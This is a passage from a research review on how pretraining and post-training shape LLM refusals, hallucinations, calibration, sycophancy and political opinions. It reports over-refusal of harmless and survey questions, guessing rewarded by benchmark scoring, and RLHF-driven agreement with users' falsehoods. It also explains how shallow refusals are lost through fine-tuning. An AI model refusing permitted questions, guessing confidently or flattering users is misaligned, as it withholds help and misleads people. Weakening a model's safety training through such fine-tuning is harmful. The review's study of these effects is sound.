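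A model that reacts strongly to content also refuses some harmless prompts. Llama 3 was the most cautious model in this study, and the small Llama 3 in Al Hasan and Biswas's tests refused 11% of harmless prompts. Both results would follow if Llama models respond to alarming words wherever they appear.

### Reading the answer behind a refusal

None of these studies measures what a model would have answered in place of a refusal. Researchers can estimate this for survey questions, because the possible answers are a short list of numbers and the model gives each one a probability.

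Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, tested 26 models on 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index. The surveys supplied 1.53 million human responses from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. The team classed 47 questions as benign, such as how important family is, 788 as moderate and 29 as sensitive. The sensitive questions cover subjects that safety training often targets, including homosexuality, domestic violence, gender equality and religious tolerance. The team varied the prompts, for example by asking the model to answer as a person of a given nationality or mentioning no nationality, and by using English or a national language.

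Suppose a model refuses a question with a four-point scale, and its reply begins with "I", as in "I cannot answer". Just before that token, its output distribution might have looked like this invented example:

| First token | Probability | Share among valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.90 | |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Zahraei and colleagues discard every token that isn't a valid answer and rescale the rest to sum to one. The expected answer here is 0.10·1 + 0.10·2 + 0.60·3 + 0.20·4 = 2.9. They compare it with the survey average for the country:

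score = 1 − |ŷ − y_human| / (y_max − y_min)

Here ŷ is the model's answer or expected answer, y_human is the survey average, and y_max and y_min are the highest and lowest values on the scale. If the survey average is 3.0, the score is 1 − 0.1/3, or 0.97.

Instruction-tuned models, which had completed post-training, refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones. Zahraei and colleagues call the difference of 11.5 percentage points a "safety tax". The difference was 37.6 points for ALLaM, a model specialised in Arabic, and slightly negative for GPT-5. It didn't consistently rise or fall with model size. Some refusals are hard to defend. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 refused to rate, from an Egyptian's point of view, whether terrorism is ever justified. Survey respondents in Egypt gave an average answer of 1.1 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10.

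On the sensitive questions, the answers that models withheld scored 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers they gave. Zahraei and colleagues call this the "alignment veto", meaning that safety training blocks a fairly accurate answer the model has formed. Withheld answers also scored higher within 19 of the 23 models that had gone through at least some post-training.

Their results for Olmo's training stages also speak against the idea that post-training erases the answers.

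| Olmo 3 32B checkpoint | Refusals of sensitive questions | Score of the answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| SFT | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| DPO | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| Final, after reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

Refusals nearly quadrupled from SFT to the final model, but the accuracy of the remaining answers didn't fall. The base model's "refusals" are probably mostly replies without a usable number, since it had not yet learned to answer as an assistant. Accuracy rose by 0.071 during DPO, more than twice the gap between withheld and given answers, so Zahraei and colleagues' statement that accuracy "barely moves" after SFT is true only of the last training stage.

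A model could also appear to keep its accuracy by refusing the questions it would have got wrong. To check this in the smaller Olmo, the team scored only the cases that all four checkpoints answered. The score still rose, from 0.513 in the base model to 0.581 after DPO.

### How strong is the evidence for a veto?

The gap of 0.028 between withheld and given answers is small. On a four-point scale, the withheld answer is about 0.08 points closer to the survey average. The comparison also slightly favours the withheld answers, because each is an average over all the options while each given answer is a single whole number, and an average is more likely to be near the survey average. When Zahraei and colleagues used averages for both and compared refusals with answers to the same question, the gap was 0.025 (p = 0.025), based on only 29 questions.

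They also had three language models rate the sensitivity of all 864 questions. The top quarter formed a wider group of 222 that included the original 29, and in this group the gap in scores was zero. The team suggests that the veto affects only the topics that safety training directly targets. That may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and the 29 questions could also be an unusual sample.

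The team got a more robust result by comparing whole distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The withheld distributions were closer to the human ones on both the 29 questions (0.259 against 0.320) and the 222 (0.318 against 0.346). But human distributions are spread out, because people in any country disagree with each other. If a model spreads its leftover probability more evenly when it refuses, its distribution could be closer to the human one without containing any extra knowledge.

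Reading a model's answer from the probabilities of the options is least reliable for refusals, where it matters most. When models did answer, the most probable option matched their answer 92.5% of the time. Refusals can't be checked this way, and in them the option digits may share only a tiny part of the probability. In a further test on one model, reversing the numbering of the options changed a question's score by 0.147 on average, about six times the gap under discussion. Zahraei and colleagues therefore base no claim on any single question.

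Another test measured whether the withheld answers fit the country in the prompt better than other countries. In most models, they fit it only slightly better. The withheld answers may therefore reflect a rough idea of opinion in the region, with little knowledge of how Jordan differs from Morocco.

Mislabelled refusals turned out to be a smaller problem. A language model labelled the refusals, and three people who checked 500 of them found that 27% contained a real answer, typically a number after a long disclaimer. After the team removed such cases, the gap in scores grew from 0.025 to 0.030. The average safety tax for all 26 models, including base models, fell only from 7.3 to 6.2 points.

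There is fairly good evidence that models that refuse these questions are, on average, no less informed than models that answer them, so a refusal is not a sign of ignorance. The stronger claim, that the suppressed answer is better, has less support because the margin is small.

### Suppressed knowledge and wrong knowledge

Safety training isn't responsible for every poor result in this study. Zahraei and colleagues distinguish two failures that need different remedies. In a suppression failure, the model often refuses a question but is accurate when it does answer. Changing the preference data could help, because the model already has the knowledge. In a representation failure, the model answers readily but incorrectly. It needs better training data about the region, because making it less cautious would only produce more wrong answers.

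Of the 29 sensitive questions, the team assigned 11 to suppression and nine to wrong knowledge, and models handled the other nine reasonably well. A statistical method that groups the questions without a preset refusal cut-off also put all 11 suppressed questions among the often-refused ones. However, the team chose the boundary between accurate and inaccurate answers.

| Topic | Questions | Refused | Score when answered |
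|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality and related topics | 3 | 42% | 0.58 |
| Domestic violence | 3 | 27% | 0.84 |
| Gender equality | 8 | 22% | 0.58 |
| Religious tolerance | 6 | 21% | 0.67 |
| Racial and ethnic tolerance | 3 | 7% | 0.69 |

Homosexuality and gender equality have the same score, 0.58, so the paper's figures don't support presenting the first as the clearest case of suppression and the second as the clearest case of wrong knowledge. Questions about domestic violence fit suppression better, because the models refuse them fairly often and their answers are accurate. On homosexuality, the models seem to show both suppression and wrong knowledge.

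The accuracy of the models' answers also varied by country, from a low of 0.53 for Algeria to a high of 0.73 for Palestine. Yet the models refused 35% of the sensitive questions about Palestine, more than for any other country. A test that scores only the answers given would miss most of the effect of these refusals.

Zahraei and colleagues trace the start of the suppression to preference optimisation. In Tulu 3, another open model, they found an internal feature active on 29% of the sensitive questions and none of the benign ones, and it was already present after direct preference optimisation (DPO). They could not find a comparable feature in Olmo or Llama. Interventions on the refusal direction did change how often Llama 3.1 refused survey questions, so models may share the general mechanism but differ in the details.

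### How far into an answer does safety training reach?

A model can refuse even if post-training leaves the answer in place, and much of the refusal comes from the first few words of its response. In 2023, Lin and colleagues noticed that the tokens on which base and aligned models disagree cluster near the start of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, a 2024 paper by Qi, Panda and colleagues, compared base and aligned models' output distributions at each position of harmful answers and found that they diverged mostly in the first few tokens. Further in, the aligned model predicted nearly the same continuation as its base model.

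This can happen because, at the optimum of preference training, answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds. Suppose that the reward depends only on whether an answer complies, hedges or refuses, and that the first token reveals which. All answers with the same first token then have the same reward, so training changes only the first token's probabilities. Even a perfectly trained model would continue a compliant opening exactly as the reference model would.

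Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give a different explanation in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*. They argue that gradients concentrate on the early tokens of an answer, so training ends before the later positions have changed much. This is plausible because the size of a next-token correction is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives the correct token, and the early tokens of a refusal make the later ones easy to predict. In the refusal "I cannot help with that", a base model may give "cannot" a probability of 0.02 after "I", so the correction is 0.98. After "I cannot help", it may already give "with" a probability of 0.95, so the correction is only 0.05.

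Bach and colleagues use what they call base-favoured tokens to identify where an aligned model keeps the base model's preferences in situations that matter for safety. They then train the model further at these undertrained positions, partly by having it learn from a teacher's output distributions. In Llama and Qwen models, this greatly improved resistance to attacks and preserved general abilities.

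The two explanations are compatible, but they suggest different fixes. If the training signal is too weak at later positions in the answer, more training on those positions should help. If the objective never rewards a change at those positions, the training data need answers that share an opening but differ in safety later on. Qi and colleagues tried the second approach by training on examples that begin with harmful content and then turn into a refusal, which extended the effect of safety training further into the answer.

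Shallow safety is a weakness because, if a model's first words go wrong for any reason, little else keeps the rest of its answer safe. This weakness needn't be permanent. OpenAI reports that new safety training made GPT-6 Astra considerably more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over long interactions, but it doesn't show how the change is spread across an answer's tokens.

### Refusals under later training

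Companies often fine-tune an aligned model on their own data, such as customer questions or code. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on even ordinary, harmless conversations could make Llama 2 Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with harmful requests more often.

Almost every example in such data shows the assistant complying, so each one makes a compliant opening a little more likely, even though none contains an argument against refusing. The network uses the same parameters for harmful requests, so the effect carries over to them. Suppose an aligned model refuses a dangerous request with probability 0.95. The log-odds of refusal are ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. If fine-tuning lowers them by 3, the probability of refusal drops to 0.49. The actual shift should be smaller on harmful requests than on ordinary ones, because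 the model represents them differently, but a refusal that depends on a few tokens is still easy to lose. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that penalising changes to the opening tokens during fine-tuning preserved more of the model's safety, as we would expect if refusal depends on those tokens. Other researchers try to make refusal more durable by changing the pretraining text.

Later training can weaken refusals or strengthen them. Reinforcement learning without safety prompts slightly lowered the small Olmo 3 Instruct model's safety score, but a longer run raised the larger reasoning model's score. In Zahraei and colleagues' tests, the last training stage nearly doubled how often the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model refused sensitive survey questions, from 18.6% to 35.7%. Training without safety examples can therefore make a model less careful with harmful requests or more reluctant to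 answer sensitive survey questions, so developers have to measure both after every stage.

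## Which stage makes a model state falsehoods?

Besides refusing questions they can answer, models sometimes respond with plausible falsehoods when they have no basis for an answer. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

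Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining creates hallucinations and that post-training lets them persist, because developers score models in a way that rewards guessing.

### Why pretraining produces errors

They compare writing true statements with recognising them. A language model gives every statement a probability, so it can serve as a classifier that accepts statements above some threshold and rejects the rest. If nothing in the training text helps separate true statements from false ones, this classifier will fail, and the model will also generate falsehoods.

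To make this exact, let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones. The threshold is 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. The classifier's test is an even mix of valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in text, and random false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 · misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof considers false statements that the classifier accepts separately from those it rejects. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts a share a of the false statements. The model gives each of these a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates one of them with probability at least a. Suppose the classifier also wrongly rejects a share b of the valid text. The model's total probability for rejected statements differs from b by δ, so it is at least b − δ. Valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, because each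 has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest must be false. The model therefore generates a false statement with probability at least a + b − |V|/|E| − δ, where a + b is twice the misclassification rate.

After pretraining, δ should be small. If the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, rescaling that total would lower the next-token loss, so training tends to remove the difference.

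Birthdays are a clear case, because almost nothing else in a text predicts them. Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved a lower bound for arbitrary facts of this kind in 2024. The newer paper extends it to questions and to the answer "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of those examples whose fact appears exactly once, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for a birthday.

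Suppose the text contains 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are the only mention of a person's birthday. Then s is 0.20, the second term is 0.005 and the third is 0.015. If δ is zero, the model gets at least 18% of birthday questions wrong, provided each person comes up as often in the questions as in the text. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model would get at most about 20% wrong, so the bound could not be much higher. The bound is weaker for smaller samples, falling to 7.7% with one million statements and the same s.

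The number of facts that appear only once indicates how many facts are missing. Alan Turing showed that the share of a sample consisting of items that appear only once estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements appear only once, about 20% of further statements would concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen, so it can only guess them. Real models probably do worse, because they also forget many facts they saw only once.

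People who write about a birthday usually give the date, so a model that predicts their text well must give one too, even though it would make no errors if it always answered "I don't know."

Some errors have causes other than a missing fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and counted one D. The researchers attribute V3's errors to an inability to do the task, since models read tokens such as "EEP" rather than single letters. Base models also repeat falsehoods from their training text, and post-training reduces some of these, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

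### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring rewards guessing instead. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess that is right with probability p scores p points on average, so even a random guess at someone's birthday (p = 1/365) scores better on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined scored answers this way, and the tenth gave partial credit for uncertainty.

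The same arithmetic applies when the score is a training signal, as in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning on math problems. If one of eight attempts is a lucky guess and the other seven fail, that guess gets an advantage of +0.875. An "I don't know" among the other seven gets −0.125, the same as a wrong answer.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then scores better on average than "I don't know" only if the answer's probability of being right, p, is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a guess with p = 0.6 earns 0.6 − 0.4 · 9 = −3 points on average. They want the main benchmarks to adopt this rule because a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence compared with the many tests that reward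 guessing.

### Objections to the argument

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, contrary to what some writers have concluded. A program could answer questions from a database and a calculator, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never make an error. This is consistent with the theorem because the program's output would not resemble ordinary text, so its δ would be large.

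The proof applies however a model produces its text, so a model that generated whole statements at once would face the same bound. This counts against those who blame word-by-word generation, in which a model writes "Adam Kalai was born on" and then has to supply a date. Web search supplies many missing facts, but when a search finds nothing, the usual scoring still rewards guessing.

The assumptions are less realistic. The theorem assumes the training text is free of errors, though Kalai and colleagues argue that errors would only raise the model's error rate. The bound based on one-off facts also assumes that correct answers are random. Most facts are more predictable than birthdays. A person's name, for example, gives clues to their nationality and native language. The 20% in the example is therefore not an estimate for facts in general.

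The argument about post-training has less support. It shows that guessing is the best strategy on most tests, but not that the way these tests are scored makes finished models guess. Testing that would require training the same model with and without a penalty for wrong answers. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describes the work as "entirely theoretical".

### Calibration before and after post-training

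A model could guess often and still be useful if its confidence showed which answers to trust. Calibration is the match between confidence and how often the model is right. Researchers can take a model's confidence from the probability of the option it chooses, ask the model for a percentage, or draw many answers and count how many agree in meaning. They then group the answers by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

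ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. An invented test with 100 answers might look like this:

| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.55 | 50 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.5 · 0.15 + 0.5 · 0.05 = 0.10. Uninformative confidence can still have a low ECE. A model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence has an ECE of zero. Many studies therefore also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

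The next-token loss encourages calibration. Suppose a model cannot tell a set of two-option questions apart, and option A is right for 60% of them. Its average loss is 0.67 if it gives A a probability of 0.6 and 0.98 if it gives A a probability of 0.9, so training moves the probability toward 0.6.

Reward-based training moves the model away from that point. If a right answer earns one point, A earns 0.6 on average and B earns 0.4. With β = 0.1, the optimum of preference training multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.2/0.1), or 7.4, which raises its probability from 0.6 to 0.92. A is still right only 60% of the time. If the model samples its answers from these probabilities, its accuracy rises from 52% to 58%. So training can improve accuracy while damaging calibration.

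The best-known evidence is OpenAI's 2023 calibration charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The base model was well calibrated, but the version after reinforcement learning was less so.

Open models show a similar pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1%. Putting the questions in a chat template raised ECE by another 2.74%. The paper gives the total ECE increase as 15.8%, which is the sum of the two, so these figures are probably percentage points. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that instruction-tuned models are much more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from the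 user.

Researchers disagree about which part of post-training makes models miscalibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral 7B and finds that the one trained with SFT and then DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT-only versions were better calibrated. The paper attributes this to the loss function, which rewards accurate probabilities in SFT but not in DPO. However, *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) attributes the problem to SFT as well. It reports that instruction tuning made open models overconfident on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, whichever dataset their developers had used.

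Both results can be right. SFT trains a model to match its training answers, usually one confident answer per prompt. That doesn't guarantee that the model's confidence will match its accuracy on new questions. The Mistral comparison also covers only one model family, and it measures confidence in the meaning of an answer rather than in a multiple-choice option.

Post-training often harms calibration, but changing the training can prevent much of the damage. Label smoothing sets the target probability of the right token slightly below 1 and spreads the remainder over other tokens. This reduced calibration error on MMLU with hardly any loss of accuracy, and *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports the same benefit in a multilingual setting. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025)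 describes using the model's own token-level confidence as a reward, which improved calibration on math and multiple-choice questions without lowering accuracy.

Base models aren't always well calibrated either. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, they were calibrated on math when they answered immediately, but underconfident when they reasoned step by step first. The result of a comparison can therefore depend on whether the models reason before they answer.

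### How often finished models guess

Users rarely see a model's probabilities, so for them it matters more whether the model answers at all. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of this with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. The company behind it, Artificial Analysis, defines a model's hallucination rate as

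incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

This is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) give these rates for the version of the test introduced in October 2026:

| Model and reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
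|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% |
| LFM3-1.7B | 8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (maximum) | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum) | 59% |

The hallucination rate measures a model's willingness to guess, not how little it knows. LFM3-1.7B is a very small model, while GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% right at maximum effort and had a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its scale implies, about 12% of its answers were wrong and 9% were partial or missing. Its hallucination rate would then be roughly 57%, even though few of its answers were false. A model with a lower rate can still give more false answers if it knows much less.

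Models have improved since the first version of the test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it, even the best models gave correct answers only slightly more often than incorrect ones. The test puts part of Kalai and colleagues' proposal into practice, because its net score penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. It is one of nine evaluations in the company's general ranking (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Developers who compete for a high rank therefore now have some reason to discourage guessing.

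Comparing finished models cannot show which stage of training caused the differences. Gemini and GPT models differ in their pretraining text, size and post-training, and their developers do not release the base models. Comparing successive models from one company is a little more informative. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. The rate fell mainly because the newer model abstained more often, which looks like an effect of post-training. But OpenAI may also have changed the base model, and a better base model could make it easier to learn when to abstain.

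### Falsehoods that post-training adds

Post-training can also create new errors. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model on new facts could lower its hallucination rate at first but later raised it. The rate may rise because examples containing facts the model doesn't know teach it to state details even when it has no basis for them.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, has a different cause. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites work by Sharma and colleagues showing that RLHF can increase it. Models then adjust their confidence to fit the user's beliefs.

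The formula for preference training shows how it could make a model agree with a falsehood. Suppose a user insists on a wrong date, and the reference model corrects the user with probability 0.8 and agrees with probability 0.2. If human raters tend to like agreement, the reward model may score agreeing one point higher than correcting. With β = 0.5, training would then multiply the odds of agreeing by 7.4, raising the probability from 0.2 to 0.65.

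A model can make this error without any gap in its knowledge, unlike when it guesses a birthday. It may still hold the correct date, since post-training leaves the direction that separates true from false statements almost unchanged. More pretraining on dates would therefore not fix the problem, but better preference data might. Preference training may not be the only source of sycophancy, because pretraining text also contains many conversations where people agree with each other.

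### Weakly held knowledge can disappear

Post-training may also damage what a base model has learned. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested this with grammar. They used 121,305 pairs of sentences in 101 languages, where one sentence is correct and the other has a single wrong inflection, such as "many details remains". A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. The results for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 were:

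| Result | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Correct before and after post-training | 78.2% |
| Correct only before (lost) | 14.5% |
| Correct only after (gained) | 2.9% |
| Wrong both times | 4.5% |

All six model families lost more items than they gained. The ratio of losses to gains ranged from 1.4 (Qwen 3.5) to 5 (Gemma 4). The lost items were mostly ones where the base model only weakly favored the correct sentence. In Gemma, the base model typically made the correct sentence about 150 times as probable as the wrong one for items it later lost, and about 3,000 times as probable for items it kept.

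The models also lost a larger share of items in languages with little text on the web. Gemma lost 25.4% of the items it had solved in the rarest languages and 8.0% in the most common ones. Weak knowledge does not fully explain this, because the odds of losing an item were 2.3 to 4.3 times as high in the rarest languages even when the base models' preferences were equally strong. This may be partly because post-training data are mostly in widely used languages, but the developers do not publish enough detail to check.

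Some of the loss may come from the prompt format, because Chen and Jumelet gave the base models plain text and the post-trained models a chat template. When they asked the models directly which sentence was correct, Gemma's average accuracy across languages fell only from 84.4% for the base model to 82.3% for the post-trained model, compared with a fall from 85.6% to 76.1% when they compared the sentences' probabilities. So the post-trained Gemma could still identify many correct sentences to which it no longer gave the higher probability.

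The test covers only agreement between subjects and verbs or participles. Rarely mentioned facts may be vulnerable in the same way, since base models probably learn them weakly too. Testing this would require tracking individual facts from the base model through post-training.

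## Where do a model's political opinions and values come from?

Chatbots tend to favour one side when a questionnaire makes them choose on issues such as abortion or taxes, where training has no correct answer to reward. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) reviews earlier studies that gave language models such questionnaires, all of which found left-leaning opinions. In one of these studies, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) found a stronger lean in instruction-tuned models than in base models. They suspected that the difference came from the crowdworkers who write training examples, who tend to be young, well educated and liberal.

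That explanation points to post-training. But base models lean too, and the text they learn from is far from neutral.

### How the training text leans

Ceron and colleagues sampled text from the separate training datasets of three model families, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They excluded code, mathematics and non-English text, then had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The neutral label covers centrist documents and the great majority that are nonpolitical.

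| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 SFT data | Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3 DPO data | Preference optimisation | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

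The post-training data contain less political text than the pretraining data, and that text leans further left, mainly because so little of it is right-leaning. From Olmo's pretraining data to its SFT data, the share of left-leaning text falls by about two fifths and the share of right-leaning text by about five sixths.

Safety answers may account for some of this left-leaning skew. When the team sorted the political documents by topic, one frequent topic in the SFT data had keywords such as "harmful", "stereotypes" and "respect". An assistant that declines to endorse a stereotype is defending a minority, and the labelling models could easily classify that as left-leaning. Ceron and colleagues did not test how much of the skew comes from such answers.

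The labels are also imperfect. The labelling models identified 75% of the news articles that human experts had rated right-leaning but only 59% of those rated left-leaning, so the true ratios of left to right are probably higher. The team's second check found that 80% to 86% of documents from well-known American news outlets came from left-leaning ones, but this is less convincing because the team had classed 74 of the 94 outlets on its list (79%) as left-leaning. "Left" and "right" here also follow American party lines, so support for public healthcare may count as left-leaning even where conservatives share it.

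### Do a model's stances follow its text?

To measure the models' opinions, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from European voting advice websites, which match voters with parties. One proposes free childcare for at least three days a week. Each statement belongs to one or more of eight policy issues, and a model's stance on an issue is

stance = (1/n) · Σⱼ aⱼ·rⱼ

Here n is the number of statements on the issue that the model answered, aⱼ is 1 if agreeing with statement j supports the policy and −1 if it opposes the policy, and rⱼ is the model's response, from −1 for disagreement to 1 for agreement. The team collected 2,160 answers per statement, with 30 draws for each combination of six wordings and 12 instructions. A stance near 1 or −1 means the model's answers consistently favor one side, and a stance near zero means they don't.

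For the training text, another language model judged whether each document supports or opposes each policy. With S supporting and O opposing documents, the stance of the text is

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

RefinedWeb, for example, contained 839 documents in favour of more environmental protection and 217 against, for a score of 0.59. On tougher law and order, it contained 705 in favour and 919 against, for a score of −0.13.

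The models' stances on the eight issues correlated strongly with those in their training text (r = 0.88 on average). For Olmo 3, the correlation was 0.92 between the base model and its pretraining text, and 0.96 between the SFT model and the SFT data. The direction of the stances was the same at every stage. Ceron and colleagues conclude that pretraining already establishes the match between data and opinions.

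Each correlation is based on only eight points, so the margins of error are wide. The 95% confidence interval for the Olmo base model runs from 0.62 to 0.99. For Pythia, which often gave no valid answer, the correlation was 0.66 and the interval includes zero. The base models' opinions were also weak. Olmo had no statistically significant stance on two of the eight issues, and Pythia had none on four. The correlations don't reflect this weakness, because a model whose stances were all a tenth as strong as the text's would still have a correlation of 1.

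The choice of issues also makes a high correlation easy to reach. Four of them are left-wing policies that the text mostly supports, and four are right-wing policies that it mostly opposes. A model that took the left-wing side of every issue with equal strength would have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb, slightly higher than Falcon 2's actual 0.88. The result therefore shows that text and models both lean left, but it is weak evidence that a model learns its view on migration from the text about migration.

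The correlation between a model's stances and its training text also can't show that the stances came from that text in particular, because the pretraining datasets are so alike (r = 0.96 on average). The published correlations imply that the Olmo base model's stances correlate at 0.76 or more with those in RefinedWeb, a dataset it wasn't trained on. Ceron and colleagues say that their evidence is not causal. A causal test would require controlled retraining.

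### What post-training does to opinions

Bhatia and colleagues ran controlled experiments of this kind on post-training. They adapted prompts by people in 75 countries into 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and gave them to models. GPT-4o then judged how likely each free-form answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral.

The two SFT datasets had very different effects. WildChat consists of real conversations with ChatGPT, and Alpaca of tasks and answers written by an older OpenAI model. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the neutral share of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's answers by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca left the neutral share almost unchanged (+0.01) and raised support by 0.15.

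The models trained on WildChat and Alpaca each came to resemble their training examples. Of the WildChat conversations on these topics, 72% were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Neither dataset was meant to teach opinions. In a sample of WildChat's neutral answers, 62% were refusals or close to refusals rather than even-handed answers, so a model trained on them picks up an earlier chatbot's habit of avoiding the subject.

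Alpaca's effect is hard to describe in political terms because the dataset favours support on all topics, including abortion, where support is usually left-wing, and the death penalty, where it is usually right-wing. Training on it seems to make models more agreeable, more than it shifts their ideology.

Preference optimisation on two popular datasets changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues report "minimal to no" drift, which slightly understates the change, because one method raised support for climate action by 0.27. They attribute the generally small changes to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers differ mostly in style and length and seldom in opinion.

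To test this, they had a model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one for and one against the position in question. They then trained the WildChat version of Llama to prefer one side. PPO (the usual algorithm for RLHF) and DPO compare the model with its state after SFT, while SimPO drops that comparison. The table shows how much the share of answers on the preferred side rose.

| Method | Immigration, support preferred | Immigration, opposition preferred | Abortion, support preferred | Abortion, opposition preferred |
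|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| SimPO | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| DPO | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

Preference optimisation on clearly opposed answers can give a model strong opinions in either direction. Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO mainly amplifies the side the SFT model already favours and moves the model only partway towards the other. The immigration results fit this claim, but on abortion DPO moved the model slightly further towards opposition, the side it had rarely taken.

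They attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for moving away from the SFT model, and a weaker penalty did allow larger shifts. However, they trained with DPO at 20 times the learning rate of the other two methods, which may explain part of its lead.

Weeber and colleagues used DPO to shift the political opinions of two multilingual models to the left or to the right, by training them to agree or disagree with positions from English-language party manifestos. The shift was almost as large in German, French, Spanish and Italian as in English, so the models seem to have one set of opinions across these languages.

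### Direction and strength

Ceron and colleagues find that the pattern of opinions is already present in the base model, while Bhatia and colleagues find that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) sets a model's opinions. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the first study requires models to agree or disagree, while the second also lets them stay neutral.

A base model might support a policy in 40% of its answers, oppose it in 10% and stay neutral in 50%. After SFT on cautious conversations, the figures might be 8%, 2% and 90%. The model would still support the policy in four out of five answers that take a side, but it would take a side far less often. This large change would show up in a test with free-form answers, but not in a questionnaire that counts only agreement and disagreement.

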